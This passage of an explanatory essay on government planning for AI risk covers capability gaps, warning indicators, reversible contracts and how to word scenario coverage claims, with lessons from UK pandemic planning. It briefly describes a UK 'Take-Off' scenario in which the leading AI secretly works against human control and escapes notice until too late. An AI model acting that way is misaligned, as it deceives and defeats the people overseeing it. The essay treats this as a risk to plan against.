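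General capacity can also fail because one part is missing. In some scenarios where humans lose control of AI, the response needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 would be ready is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. The team judged that most capabilities need preparation before a crisis begins, so governments couldn't expect to improvise the missing ones.

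Warning indicators are meant to give governments time for that preparation. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for revising a plan, for example when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Triggers let planners agree on what to do even if they disagree about when it will be necessary.

An indicator is useful only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Suppose the first sign of a danger appears nine months before the harm, and a response takes four months. Somebody then has to notice the sign within five months. A review every three months would always catch it in time, but a yearly review would do so only about 42% of the time, if the sign is equally likely to appear in any month. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy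 or society in the late 2020s.

Frequent reviews don't help if the indicator measures the wrong thing. A government might track the abilities of the AI models that companies sell to the public. If the companies keep much stronger models for their own use, the indicator could stay in the safe range while the danger grows. Even daily checks wouldn't reveal the gap between public and internal models, because the indicator omits it. Asking companies for figures on how much AI has automated their research would help, but Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to collect or share them.

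One remedy is to monitor harm as well as its expected causes. A health service that counts deaths from every cause can notice a new disease before anyone has identified it. A government could do the same for AI by counting unexplained failures of payment systems or power grids. These counts can detect harm from scenarios that nobody listed, but only after the harm has started.

Reversible commitments are another way to prepare. Suppose a department can buy an AI service for five years at £10 million a year, or renew it annually at £11 million. If the service stays useful, the long contract costs £50 million and the annual one £55 million. If something makes the service useless after two years, the department still pays £50 million under the long contract but only £22 million under the annual one. With a probability $p$ of that happening, the annual contract is cheaper on average when

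$$55 - 33p < 50,$$

which means that $p$ is above about 15%. The department doesn't have to know whether a new law or a security flaw would be to blame.

The department still has to estimate $p$, and people tend to give unnamed causes too little weight. If the true probability were 30% and the department underestimated it as badly as the non-experts did in the car experiment, it would estimate 9% and sign the wrong contract.

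A right to cancel may also be less useful than it seems, because if the department dismisses the staff who used to do the work, it may be unable to function without the service. Other decisions can't be undone. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

Planners can't count on noticing what they missed and revising the plan if the harm is fast or irreversible. In the UK government's Take-Off scenario, the leading AI secretly works against human control, so the people watching it might see nothing unusual until it was too late to respond. Planners have better reason to accept incomplete coverage when the harm from a mistake would be slow, visible and repairable. When the harm would be permanent, they should work much harder to find omitted variables beforehand, and leave a larger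 margin of safety for those they don't find.

### How to word a coverage claim

In 2013 an expert committee told the UK Department of Health that an outbreak of a new infectious disease was likely, but that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that. The next year's risk assessment nevertheless put the deaths at 200, a figure based on SARS. Hallett calls the department's reliance on SARS alone a significant error. This reliance led planners to expect that a disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

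A coverage claim can lose its conditions in the same way, so they should be in the same sentence as the score. A weak claim about the UK government's 2026 set would be:

> Our scenarios cover the full range of AI futures to 2030.

A department using the set could defend this version, in which the review date is only an example:

> The Government Office for Science chose six axes with expert advice, each scored from 1 to 5. Our five scenarios reach both ends of every axis and fill 5 of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. They assume no new UK policy and AI more capable than in mid-2026. No axis covers war or British access to foreign models. The scenarios are due for review by June 2027, or sooner if either of these becomes a problem.

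The second sentence is clumsy, but a reader can check it. It gives two measures of the same five scenarios because "both ends of every scale" sounds almost complete and "5 of 15,625 cells" sounds almost empty. The report should name the axes and define their lowest and highest codes near that sentence.

Readers can use the list of exclusions to decide where to add their own tests. A department that relies on an American AI model, for example, would know to check what happens if it loses access. The list can include only omissions that somebody has noticed, so it shouldn't end with a phrase like "but is otherwise comprehensive". Saying who chose the axes helps readers work out what else might be missing and whom to ask.

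The review date keeps readers from mistaking an old claim for a current one. The 2011 influenza strategy stayed in force unchanged for more than eight years, and officials who discussed a "refresh" in 2018 and 2019 were considering only minor updates. Vallance told the inquiry that documents this important should have an expiry date. Hallett recommends reassessing the national emergency strategy at least every three years. That is probably too long for AI, since the government's own scenarios needed new definitions for their scales within that time.
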